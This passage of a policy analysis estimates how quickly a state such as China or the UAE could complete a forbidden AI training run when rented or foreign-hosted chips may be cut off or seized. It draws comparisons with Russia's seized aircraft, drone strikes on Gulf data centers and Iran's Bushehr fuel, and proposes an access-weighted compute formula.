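The delay is short because most chips that fail do some work first. A chip that breaks on day 100 has already done about two thirds of its share of the work.

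Servers usually hold eight chips. If the host abandoned a whole server whenever one chip failed, then at Meta's 9% failure rate it would lose up to eight times as many chips, and the run would take about 26 days longer instead of three. The host could avoid most of these losses by moving healthy chips from broken servers into others, but this takes trained technicians.

Sites may also have spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team training the K2 language model on 480 chips kept four servers in reserve in addition to the 60 in use, and had hardware trouble almost every week. A host with the same proportion in reserve could replace every chip that failed at Meta's 2024 rate for about nine months. A lack of spares would therefore matter in a contest lasting years, but it is a poor reason to discount seized chips in a five-month run. Missing software or staff could delay the run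 far more.

### Russia's seized aircraft

Russia's seizure of Western aircraft is the closest precedent for a state taking leased equipment that depends on a foreign manufacturer. In March 2022 Russian airlines were leasing 515 jets from abroad, according to Aviacionaldia's *Russia says 78 of its aircraft have been seized abroad* (2022). Western sanctions forced the leasing companies to end the leases and cut Russia off from most parts and services. Russia banned aircraft exports on 10 March and passed a law that let airlines put foreign-owned jets on the Russian register. Russia kept aircraft worth about $10 billion, according to KBRA's *Seized but Not Lost*.

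Most of Russia's Western-made jets kept flying after the sanctions. *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* (Philip, 2023) reports, using data from the research firm Cirium, that Russian airlines were operating 467 Airbus and Boeing jets a year later, down from 544 before the sanctions. Those totals include jets that the airlines owned. The drop of 77 nearly matches the 78 aircraft that Russia lost to seizures abroad, so the lack of parts may have grounded very few jets in the first year.

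*Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025) describes Russian airlines stripping some aircraft for parts to repair others, a practice that Russia reportedly legalised for civil aircraft in 2023. Russia also bought parts on black and grey markets and tried to make more of its own. Aeroflot, the state-controlled airline, sent Airbus aircraft to Tehran for maintenance, according to RFE/RL. Iran has decades of practice maintaining aircraft under sanctions and still flies a Boeing 747 that is nearly 50 years old.

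These methods had drawbacks. Salisbury reports that Russian airlines made 2,000 flights in 2022 on aircraft with expired parts, and that malfunctions tripled in 2023. By June 2026 the largest airlines had 130 aircraft on the ground, or 19.3% of their fleet, whereas up to 10% is normal in high season, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Авіакомпанії РФ тримають на землі 19,3% парку*. After more than four years, sanctions had thus grounded perhaps one aircraft in ten beyond the usual number.

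Individual airlines differed widely from the average. Excluding the Aeroflot group, nearly 30% of the major airlines' aircraft were out of service, according to a Kommersant analysis reported in The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). S7, the largest private airline, had about 32% of its fleet on the ground, mainly because of engine problems. Airlines with many newer Western aircraft had the most trouble. By October, Russia was asking Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

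The leasing companies mostly recovered money instead of aircraft. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the owners of 147 aircraft and 16 engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion, had lost them on the day of the export ban and that war-risk insurers had to pay, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) noted that month that most of those aircraft were still carrying passengers in Russia. The Irish leasing company AerCap has recovered about $3 billion, more than it first set aside for its losses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss*. A cloud company with similar insurance might also get its money back, but the payout would not take the chips away from the host.

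#### Where the comparison fails

A Russian crew could fly a leased Airbus the day after the lease ended because an aircraft needs no foreign login. Emirati engineers would at first be locked out of a seized cluster. The aircraft are therefore good evidence about wear and spare parts, but provide almost no evidence about the weeks of work needed to restart a seized data center.

Aircraft also work independently of one another, so an airline with 20% of its fleet on the ground can still fly the other 80%. In a synchronous training run, one faulty chip can stop all the others until the software removes it. But a failed chip doesn't endanger lives, so a host could keep using worn chips, while an airline would have to ground worn aircraft.

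The short timescale helps the host in this comparison. The run in the example would finish in about five months, while Russia's difficulties became serious only after years.

### The strikes on Gulf data centers

Unlike aircraft, data centers also cannot be moved out of danger. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two data centers in the Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a drone that hit nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

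The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power. They also set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to Brookings. Two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

Within days of the first drone strikes on its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, AWS warned that repairs would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran struck the company's sites there several more times, and AWS later indicated that they would need months to return to full operation (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). These accounts describe disruption to ordinary cloud services rather than to a large AI training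 cluster, but such a cluster depends on the same kinds of power and cooling equipment.

A strike like this could delay a breakout more than years of wear would. If a state lost two thirds of its chips halfway through the example run and could not repair them in time, the run would finish on day 292 instead of day 146.

The strikes imply that if a host locked the operator out and restarted the machines, a supplier government with forces in the region could still stop the run by destroying transformers or cooling equipment. An American president would be reluctant to bomb a partner's territory and an American company's property, particularly with the company's staff inside, but a host planning a run of several months would have to consider the possibility. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences would reliably protect such sites against sustained attacks by cheap drones.

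A third country could also destroy chips in the host state for reasons unrelated to any breakout, as Iran might have done by accident if AWS had been training models there. This risk applies equally to the chips that G42 owns, so an analyst who discounts American-run chips in Abu Dhabi because of possible strikes should also discount Emirati-owned ones and treat rented chips in Malaysia as safer in this respect.

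### What a host would gain and lose

On the earlier Emirati figures, a seizure might save only five to seven weeks. Adding Microsoft's chips to G42's would shorten the example run from 167 days to 129, based on the published licences. Adding the American companies' share would shorten it from 59 days to 12, based on one year of the reported quota. If engineers needed 30 days to restart the seized machines, the saving would fall to about 31 days on the licences and 23 on the quota. A seizure makes more sense for a much larger run, or for a host with hardly any chips of its own.

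But the host would lose its future supply of American chips. Under the reported quota, if the Emirates seized the data centers after the first year, they would gain at most 400,000 chips and lose 500,000 in every later year. The July 2026 rule removed that limit for the largest buyers, so the Emirates could now lose even more. China would struggle to replace the lost supply because its factories probably can't meet demand at home.

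Emirati investments in the United States would also be at risk. Powers (2026) reports in *Nvidia in the Gulf* that G42 and the investment firm MGX have committed to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. MGX has helped fund OpenAI and xAI, and it joined a $40 billion purchase of an American data center company. An American president could freeze such assets during an emergency. The Emirates have some leverage in return, because American AI companies rely heavily on outside capital and the Emirates could withhold money they have promised but not yet spent.

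A seizure would also hurt the host's own business. The Emirates want to be where their region rents compute, as an Emirati writer explains in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*. Foreign banks and governments would be unlikely to trust their data to a country that had just seized an American company's machines.

The threat of losing American military protection is a weaker deterrent than it was, because a government that doubts this protection has less reason to fear losing it. Powers sees Gulf investment in American AI partly as payment for security, and argues that the war with Iran showed the United States lacked the will and the means to shield its Gulf partners. That judgement may be too sweeping, because the Emirates still rely on American weapons and bases. But Emirati leaders were expressing growing frustration with Washington before the July rule, according to Just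 Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

The host could instead pressure the operators. American companies want Gulf energy and capital, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* predicts that the two sides will become more dependent on each other, though unequally. An Emirati government could demand that Oracle or Microsoft reserve more capacity for local developers and threaten their permits or power supplies if they refused. It would get fewer chips this way than by seizing the data centers, but they would come with working credentials, trained staff and spare parts. The operator could still withdraw that support if it discovered a forbidden run.

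These deterrents are strongest while the supplier is still making deliveries. Russian airlines at first hesitated to register foreign jets at home because they feared for their ties with international partners, according to Insurance Journal (2022). But by then sanctions had cut off most new aircraft and parts, so the Russian state had little left to lose by keeping the jets. Abu Dhabi could likewise lose most of its reasons not to seize the machines if the American government responded to a suspected breakout by ending access, stopping deliveries and freezing Emirati assets all at once. Closing the suspect accounts first and keeping the threat to future supplies in reserve would be more likely to prevent a seizure.

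## Weighting compute by how long access is likely to last

A state would lose a rented cluster in Johor some weeks into a breakout, and might gain a seized one in Abu Dhabi after a similar delay. An access-weighted count measures both clusters by how much work their chips would do for the state before the breakout ended. The analyst has to state how long access would last, an assumption that is only implicit in the other counts.

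The formula below is an original construction that extends the simple division used so far, so it is a proposal and not established practice.

### The formula

The analyst first sorts the state's compute into blocks of chips it would probably lose the use of at about the same time. Oracle's cluster in Johor could be one block, and Huawei chips in Chinese data centers another.

**work delivered by day T = the sum over all blocks of (daily output × expected days of access up to day T)**

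Breakout time is the first day T on which this sum reaches the number of operations needed.

A block's daily output is its number of chips times their peak speed and utilisation. The analyst finds the expected days of access by adding up the chance, for each day until T, that the state can still use the block. If access is certain to end on day 30, the expected access is 30 days for any later T. If access is equally likely to end on day 30 or never, the expected access up to day 100 is 65 days.

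The state in the earlier example has 60,000 chips of its own, rents 40,000 and needs 14.6 million chip-days. If it is certain to lose access to the rented chips on day 30, the formula gives day 224, as before. If it is equally likely to lose access on day 30 or never, the formula gives day 175.

The run would finish on day 146 if the state kept its rented chips and on day 224 if it lost them, which averages to day 185. The formula gives day 175 because it averages the work done rather than the finishing dates. It therefore counts the surplus work that a state with its rented chips could do after day 146. A state that lost them would still have seven weeks to go on day 175. When the possible outcomes are far apart, an analyst should report each one alongside the weighted estimate.

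Counting by use and counting by ownership are the two extremes of the formula. Counting by use sets the chance of access to rented chips at 100% every day, so they count in full and the run takes 146 days. Counting by ownership sets it at zero from the start, so they are excluded and the run takes 244 days. A territorial count sets the chance at 100% for every chip inside the border and zero for every chip outside it.

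A single fixed discount for rented chips can't be right for every breakout. If access ends on day 30, the state loses none of the work it planned for the rented chips in a 20-day breakout, half of it in a 60-day breakout and 87% in the 224-day example run. An analyst who always took off 50% would credit the state with 80,000 chips and expect it to finish the example run on day 183, about six weeks too early.

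### China's total

With ChinaTalk's central figures of about 1.82 million H100-equivalents at home and 1.03 million rented abroad, losing the rented chips at the start lengthens any breakout by about 56%, as calculated earlier. The increase is 33% at the low end of ChinaTalk's range for rented chips (600,000) and 99% at the high end (1.8 million).

If all these chips could work together, they would finish the example run of 5×10^26 operations in just over five days, before even a prompt cut-off. A real project would get only some of them, so the table uses two projects that would take 60 days and 365 days with uninterrupted access. With a tenth of every block, the 60-day project would complete about 5.8×10^26 operations, slightly more than the example run.

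| When access to the rented chips ends | Finish of the 60-day project | Finish of the 365-day project |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 60 | Day 365 |
| Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 520 |
| Day 30 | Day 77 | Day 554 |
| Day 7 | Day 90 | Day 567 |
| At the start | Day 94 | Day 571 |

In the short project, the date of the cut-off matters a lot. If American officials act on day 7 instead of day 30, they delay the finish by another 13 days, and if they wait until day 90, they are a month too late. In the long project, acting on day 7 instead of day 90 delays the finish by another 47 days, out of more than 500, while acting at all delays it by at least 155 days.

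The implied discounts differ just as widely. If access is cut off on day 30, the rented chips work for 30 of the short project's 77 days, so the right discount is 61%. For the long project, it is 95%.

An analyst who doesn't know the cut-off date can weight each row by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a cut-off is 30% on day 7, 40% on day 30 and 20% on day 90, with a 10% chance that access never ends. The formula gives day 73 for the short project and day 524 for the long one. The average finishing dates are slightly later, at days 76 and 532. The difference is small here because most of the possible dates are close together.

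Uncertainty about the number of rented chips has a similar effect. If the amount of work stays the same and access ends on day 30, the short project finishes between day 64 and day 84 across ChinaTalk's range, and the long one between day 541 and day 561.

#### How firm is the domestic total?

The 56% figure depends heavily on the estimate of smuggled chips, which are not rented. Using Epoch AI's median estimate instead of ChinaTalk's gives China more compute of its own, so losing the rented chips at the start of a breakout lengthens it by 51%. Across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, the increase ranges from 35% to 62%.

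The quality of the domestic chips matters too. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that a single total is an incomplete measure, in response to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. The formula can account for chip quality because each block has its own daily output. For example, if Huawei's chips delivered only half their advertised speed, China's domestic total would fall to about 1.47 million and losing the rented chips would lengthen a breakout by 70%.

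Domestic chips also wear out. ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have burned out, and Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled ones. The count also excludes H200s that Chinese companies had ordered but not yet received, which would increase the domestic total.

### The Emirati total

For the Emirates, the main uncertainty is whether the government would seize American-run chips and get them working. The following calculation uses rough assumptions about how many of these chips there are.

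G42's published licence covers 87,500 H100-equivalents, which count here as locally controlled. The hosted compute includes Microsoft's 25,800 and the first part of Stargate UAE. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts would begin operating that year. That is enough to power 100,000 Blackwells at two kilowatts each, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the chips G42 has bought could be installed at Stargate UAE, in which case they are counted twice here.

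The calculation also assumes that Emirati developers can't use the hosted chips for a forbidden run until the government seizes them, that the seizure happens on the first day, and that engineers need 30 days to restart the machines. The probabilities in the table are assumptions too.

| Chance of a seizure | Chance that the seized chips then work | Formula's answer for the example run |
|---|---|---|
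| 0% | Not relevant | 167 days |
| 10% | 50% | 149 days |
| 50% | 50% | 107 days |
| 90% | 80% | 72 days |
| 100% | 100% | 63 days |

The 107 days in the middle row should not go into a headline. For the Emirates, it would be more informative to publish the two possible outcomes and their odds. Under that row's assumptions, there is a 25% chance that the run takes 63 days and a 75% chance that it takes 167. Neither outcome is 107 days, and even the average is 141. The formula works poorly here because the hosted block is three times the size of the local one and is either all available or all lost. A partial loss is much more likely for China, because its rented chips are spread over many operators.

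Partial outcomes may become more likely in the Emirates too. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the country is replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area, after Iran named the campus as a target. An Emirati government could then seize some sites and fail to restart others. If it got half of the hosted chips working after 30 days, the run would take 83 days. The smaller sites would be harder to destroy from the air, but training one model across them would also be harder.

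Losing access to seized chips matters less as the breakout gets longer, because the state loses their use at the beginning, while engineers restart them. The opposite is true of rented chips. In the best case above, the restart takes 30 of 63 days. For a run ten times as large, it would take 30 of 425. An analyst who raised the discount on all foreign-controlled compute for longer breakouts would therefore overestimate how long the Emirates would need.

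Some locally owned chips are also missing from the published licences. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* describes an expansion by Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, in August 2026. If all 16,000 chips were in the Emirates and performed like Blackwells, they would add 40,000 H100-equivalents and shorten the run on local chips alone from 167 days to 115. The expansion includes a new data center in the United States, so some of the chips may be outside the Emirates. Finding out where they are could change the estimate more than deciding whether the chance of a successful seizure is 5% or zero.

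### Revocation during a breakout

Analysts have to estimate the chance of losing access on the assumption that a breakout is under way. In ordinary years, cloud companies very rarely cut off large customers. If they cut off 2% of them a year, an analyst who applied that rate to a 60-day breakout would estimate the chance of losing access at about 0.3% and count rented chips almost in full. That would be a serious mistake, because a breakout would give the American government a far stronger reason to act than anything that happens in an ordinary year.

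A better estimate multiplies the probabilities of each step in cutting off access. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody detects a secret breakout in time, an 80% chance that the government then orders access to end, and a 90% chance that the operators comply. The chance of revocation is then about 50%. If the state announces its breakout, detection is certain and the chance rises to 72%. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because weak evidence would make officials less likely to issue an order and foreign operators less likely to obey it.

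The state also chooses when to begin, and would presumably prefer a moment when the supplier government was busy with a war or an election, or was unsure of its evidence. The cut-off lag may therefore be longer in a real breakout than in an exercise where officials expect the problem.

If rented chips are cut off before a breakout, the analyst should remove them from the block, not raise the chance of revocation for a block of the old size. If BIS refuses licences under its November 2026 rule and half of China's rented chips are gone by next summer, the 60-day project would take 73 days on ChinaTalk's figures, given uninterrupted access to the rest. It would still take 94 days without any rented chips, so the choice between counting by use and by ownership would matter less.

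The rule might also make a later cut-off faster. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that did this could carry out an emergency order without first working out which machines it covered. The Chinese customers would probably all lose access on the same day, which is a reason to treat them as one block.

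### Chips that return to the supplier

When a cloud company closes a Chinese customer's account, somebody else can use the chips. ChinaTalk points out that American customers could presumably also rent the compute that China rents. A cut-off could therefore lengthen China's breakout time and shorten the American one.

The size of this effect depends on who owns the chips. Suppose all 1.03 million belong to the main American cloud companies, which hold about 16 million H100-equivalents. Before the cut-off, American and other customers have about 15 million and Chinese developers have 2.84 million, a ratio of about five to one. Afterwards it is nearly nine to one. Most of the change comes from China's loss, because American developers gain only about 7%. The real shift would be smaller, since Japanese, Indonesian and other foreign companies own some of the rented chips.

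American developers could benefit from the returned machines without training on them. They could serve users in Asia from data centers in Malaysia, which would free up chips in Texas for training.

Adding up published totals can count rented chips twice. An analyst who takes China's compute from ChinaTalk and American compute from Epoch AI's ownership data assigns up to a million H100-equivalents to both countries. To avoid this, the analyst can divide each rented chip's days between the two countries. In a 77-day breakout with a cut-off on day 30, the analyst would credit China with 30 days of each rented chip and the supplier with at most the other 47.

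An Emirati seizure of the hosted block would move chips in the other direction, cutting the American total by about 276,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 2% of what the large cloud companies hold.

### Caution for the rival and for the state

Leaving out rented chips is cautious for a state planning a breakout, but not for a rival that has to stop the breakout in time. For the short Chinese project, American planners would therefore assume 60 days and Chinese planners 94, even if they agreed on every fact.

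Nuclear analysts usually make assumptions that favour the rival. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* uses a calculator that produces "credible, worst-case" breakout times, meaning the fastest that Iran could credibly achieve. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, likewise give the minimum theoretical time and say that Iran would probably need longer. But not all their assumptions are extreme. They assume that one centrifuge model does four units of enrichment work a year rather than its nominal five, much as an estimate of training time allows for utilisation below 100%.

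An estimate suited to one side's decision can mislead the other side. If American officials relied on an ownership count because its data were the best, they might believe they had 94 days and find that China had finished in 60. A Chinese planner who used the American worst-case estimate could begin a project that was certain to overrun.

The United States is also unusual in being both China's rival and its supplier, so its officials can influence the cut-off lag as well as forecast it. They need the 60-day figure to know how quickly they must act, and the rest of the table to see what acting would achieve. On ChinaTalk's figures, each day earlier that they cut off access delays China by a little over half a day, as long as the project is still running when access ends.

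### Suppliers that might not revoke

The discussion so far has assumed that the supplier's government wants to stop the breakout, but an allied government might not. If the United Arab Emirates broke an agreement in order to get ahead of China, some American officials might regard the project as useful and leave the machines on.

Recent American policy gives some support to this idea. ServerNews (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the United States decided in July 2026 to ease chip sales to the Emirates, which had sought this access for years, after they actively helped it in the war in the Middle East. This case involved purchases rather than a forbidden training run, but it suggests that American decisions about Emirati chips depend on what else the two governments need from each other.

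A friendly supplier could even increase the state's compute by lending it chips beyond those it currently rents, in which case the formula's maximum would be too low. The analyst therefore needs separate estimates for a breakout that the supplier opposes and one that it tolerates, because averaging them would give a date that fits neither case.

### Russian fuel at Bushehr

Nuclear analysts have faced a similar question about a friendly supplier. Iran's only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel that Iran is supposed to send back after use. TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements* traces this arrangement to a protocol the two governments signed in 2005.

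The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium stockpile to 300 kilograms but exempted some reactor fuel. Under *Annex I*, the deal's technical terms as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors did not count towards the limit. Iran also declared that it intended to ship out all its spent fuel. Fuel made in Iran was exempt only if a technical group agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into the uranium gas that centrifuges use. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* objected that, with reactor fuel exempt, Iran would probably hold more than the equivalent of 300 kilograms at any given time.

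Breakout estimates also leave out the Russian fuel at Bushehr. Lincy and Milhollin calculated in June 2025 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week, using only its centrifuges and its stock of uranium gas. They neither discounted the Russian fuel nor mentioned doing so. This is largely because the usual definition of breakout, which the Congressional Research Service also uses, covers only uranium. The spent fuel at Bushehr matters for its plutonium, a different bomb material.

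Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues in *Something to Talk About* that the omission is dangerous. He says that Russia never took the spent fuel back and that 210 tons of it are now at the plant. From the reactor's total heat output, he estimates that this fuel contains about 2,100 kilograms of plutonium. At 10 kilograms a bomb, that would be enough for more than 200 weapons.

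Iran would first have to separate the plutonium from the rest of the fuel. Sokolski cites a 1977 study in which American government auditors examined a small separation plant that would take up to six months to build. The plant could produce a bomb's worth of plutonium after ten days of operation and another every day after that. International inspectors could miss the removal of the fuel, because they last visited Bushehr in August 2025 and their cameras record for 90 days before anyone sees the footage. A similar 90-day gap in monitoring rented chips would let China finish the 60-day project unnoticed.

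Other writers think the risk is small. The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026), an opinion article, accepts that the spent fuel has piled up despite the agreement but considers its use in weapons highly unlikely. It argues that plutonium from a power reactor is relatively unsuitable for bombs and that Iran would need complex equipment to extract it. Sokolski counters the first point by citing the US Energy Department's conclusion in the 1990s that all reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi has also called the danger overstated, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). By contrast, WHMI's *Experts warn Trump administration any Iran deal must close plutonium pathway* reports that Jason Brodsky of the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran wants any new deal to cover plutonium.

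Bushehr is a precedent for leaving foreign-supplied material out of breakout estimates, but it does little to justify the practice. Russia, a supplier friendly to Iran, promised that the spent fuel would be returned, yet the fuel was still there after some fifteen years of operation. If Iran now diverted it, Russia could stop sending new fuel and withdraw its engineers, but the 210 tons would stay in the pond. Russia's presence at the plant also shrank during the 2026 war. Of the 639 Russians still there after a first evacuation, about half had left by late March, and the state nuclear company Rosatom planned to keep only a few dozen.

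The closest match in computing is the hosted block in Abu Dhabi, where the equipment would stay within the host's reach whatever the contract said. Rented chips in Malaysia are different because an operator can end a customer's access without collecting the equipment.

Leaving out a source of material also does less harm in a nuclear estimate than in an AI one. Uranium and plutonium are alternative routes to a first bomb, so the faster route sets the breakout time. When Iran could enrich enough uranium in a week, a plutonium route that might take more than six months didn't affect the estimate. Blocks of chips, by contrast, all contribute to the same training run, so leaving out any large block changes the estimated date. The American and Israeli strikes have made it harder to justify leaving plutonium out of the nuclear estimate. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Blocking Iran's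 Other Option* puts the enriched uranium buried under rubble at about ten bombs' worth, and if Iran can't reach it, plutonium may no longer be the slower route.

### Invented probabilities

One objection to an access-weighted count is that nobody knows the probabilities. Neither a cut-off nor a seizure has a close precedent, so an analyst who assigns a 40% chance to a cut-off on day 30 is guessing. The formula turns that guess into a date, such as day 73, and people may quote the date without mentioning the guess.

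Leaving the probabilities out still involves a guess, however. Counting by ownership amounts to assuming a 100% chance of a cut-off, and counting by use amounts to assuming zero. Both are stronger claims than 40%, and neither has better evidence.

Analysts can reduce the false precision by publishing ranges and their assumptions. The range is roughly two to three months for the short Chinese project and a year to nineteen months for the long one. Lincy and Milhollin's footnotes are a useful model. They list Iran's uranium stock and the assumed output of each type of centrifuge and material needed for each weapon, so a reader who disagrees with one number can redo the calculation.

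Ranges have a weakness too, because readers can choose whichever end suits them. An official who wants an early strike will quote two months, and one who wants to wait will quote three. Readers may also take a range of a year to nineteen months as confirmation that the analysts know very little.

Much of the answer doesn't need probabilities, though. If access is cut off on any day in the first three months, the long project finishes between day 520 and day 571, so the analyst mainly has to judge whether access would end at all. For shorter projects, the analyst can publish the table of cut-off dates without weighting the rows. Officials who know how quickly their government could act can then find the row that applies.
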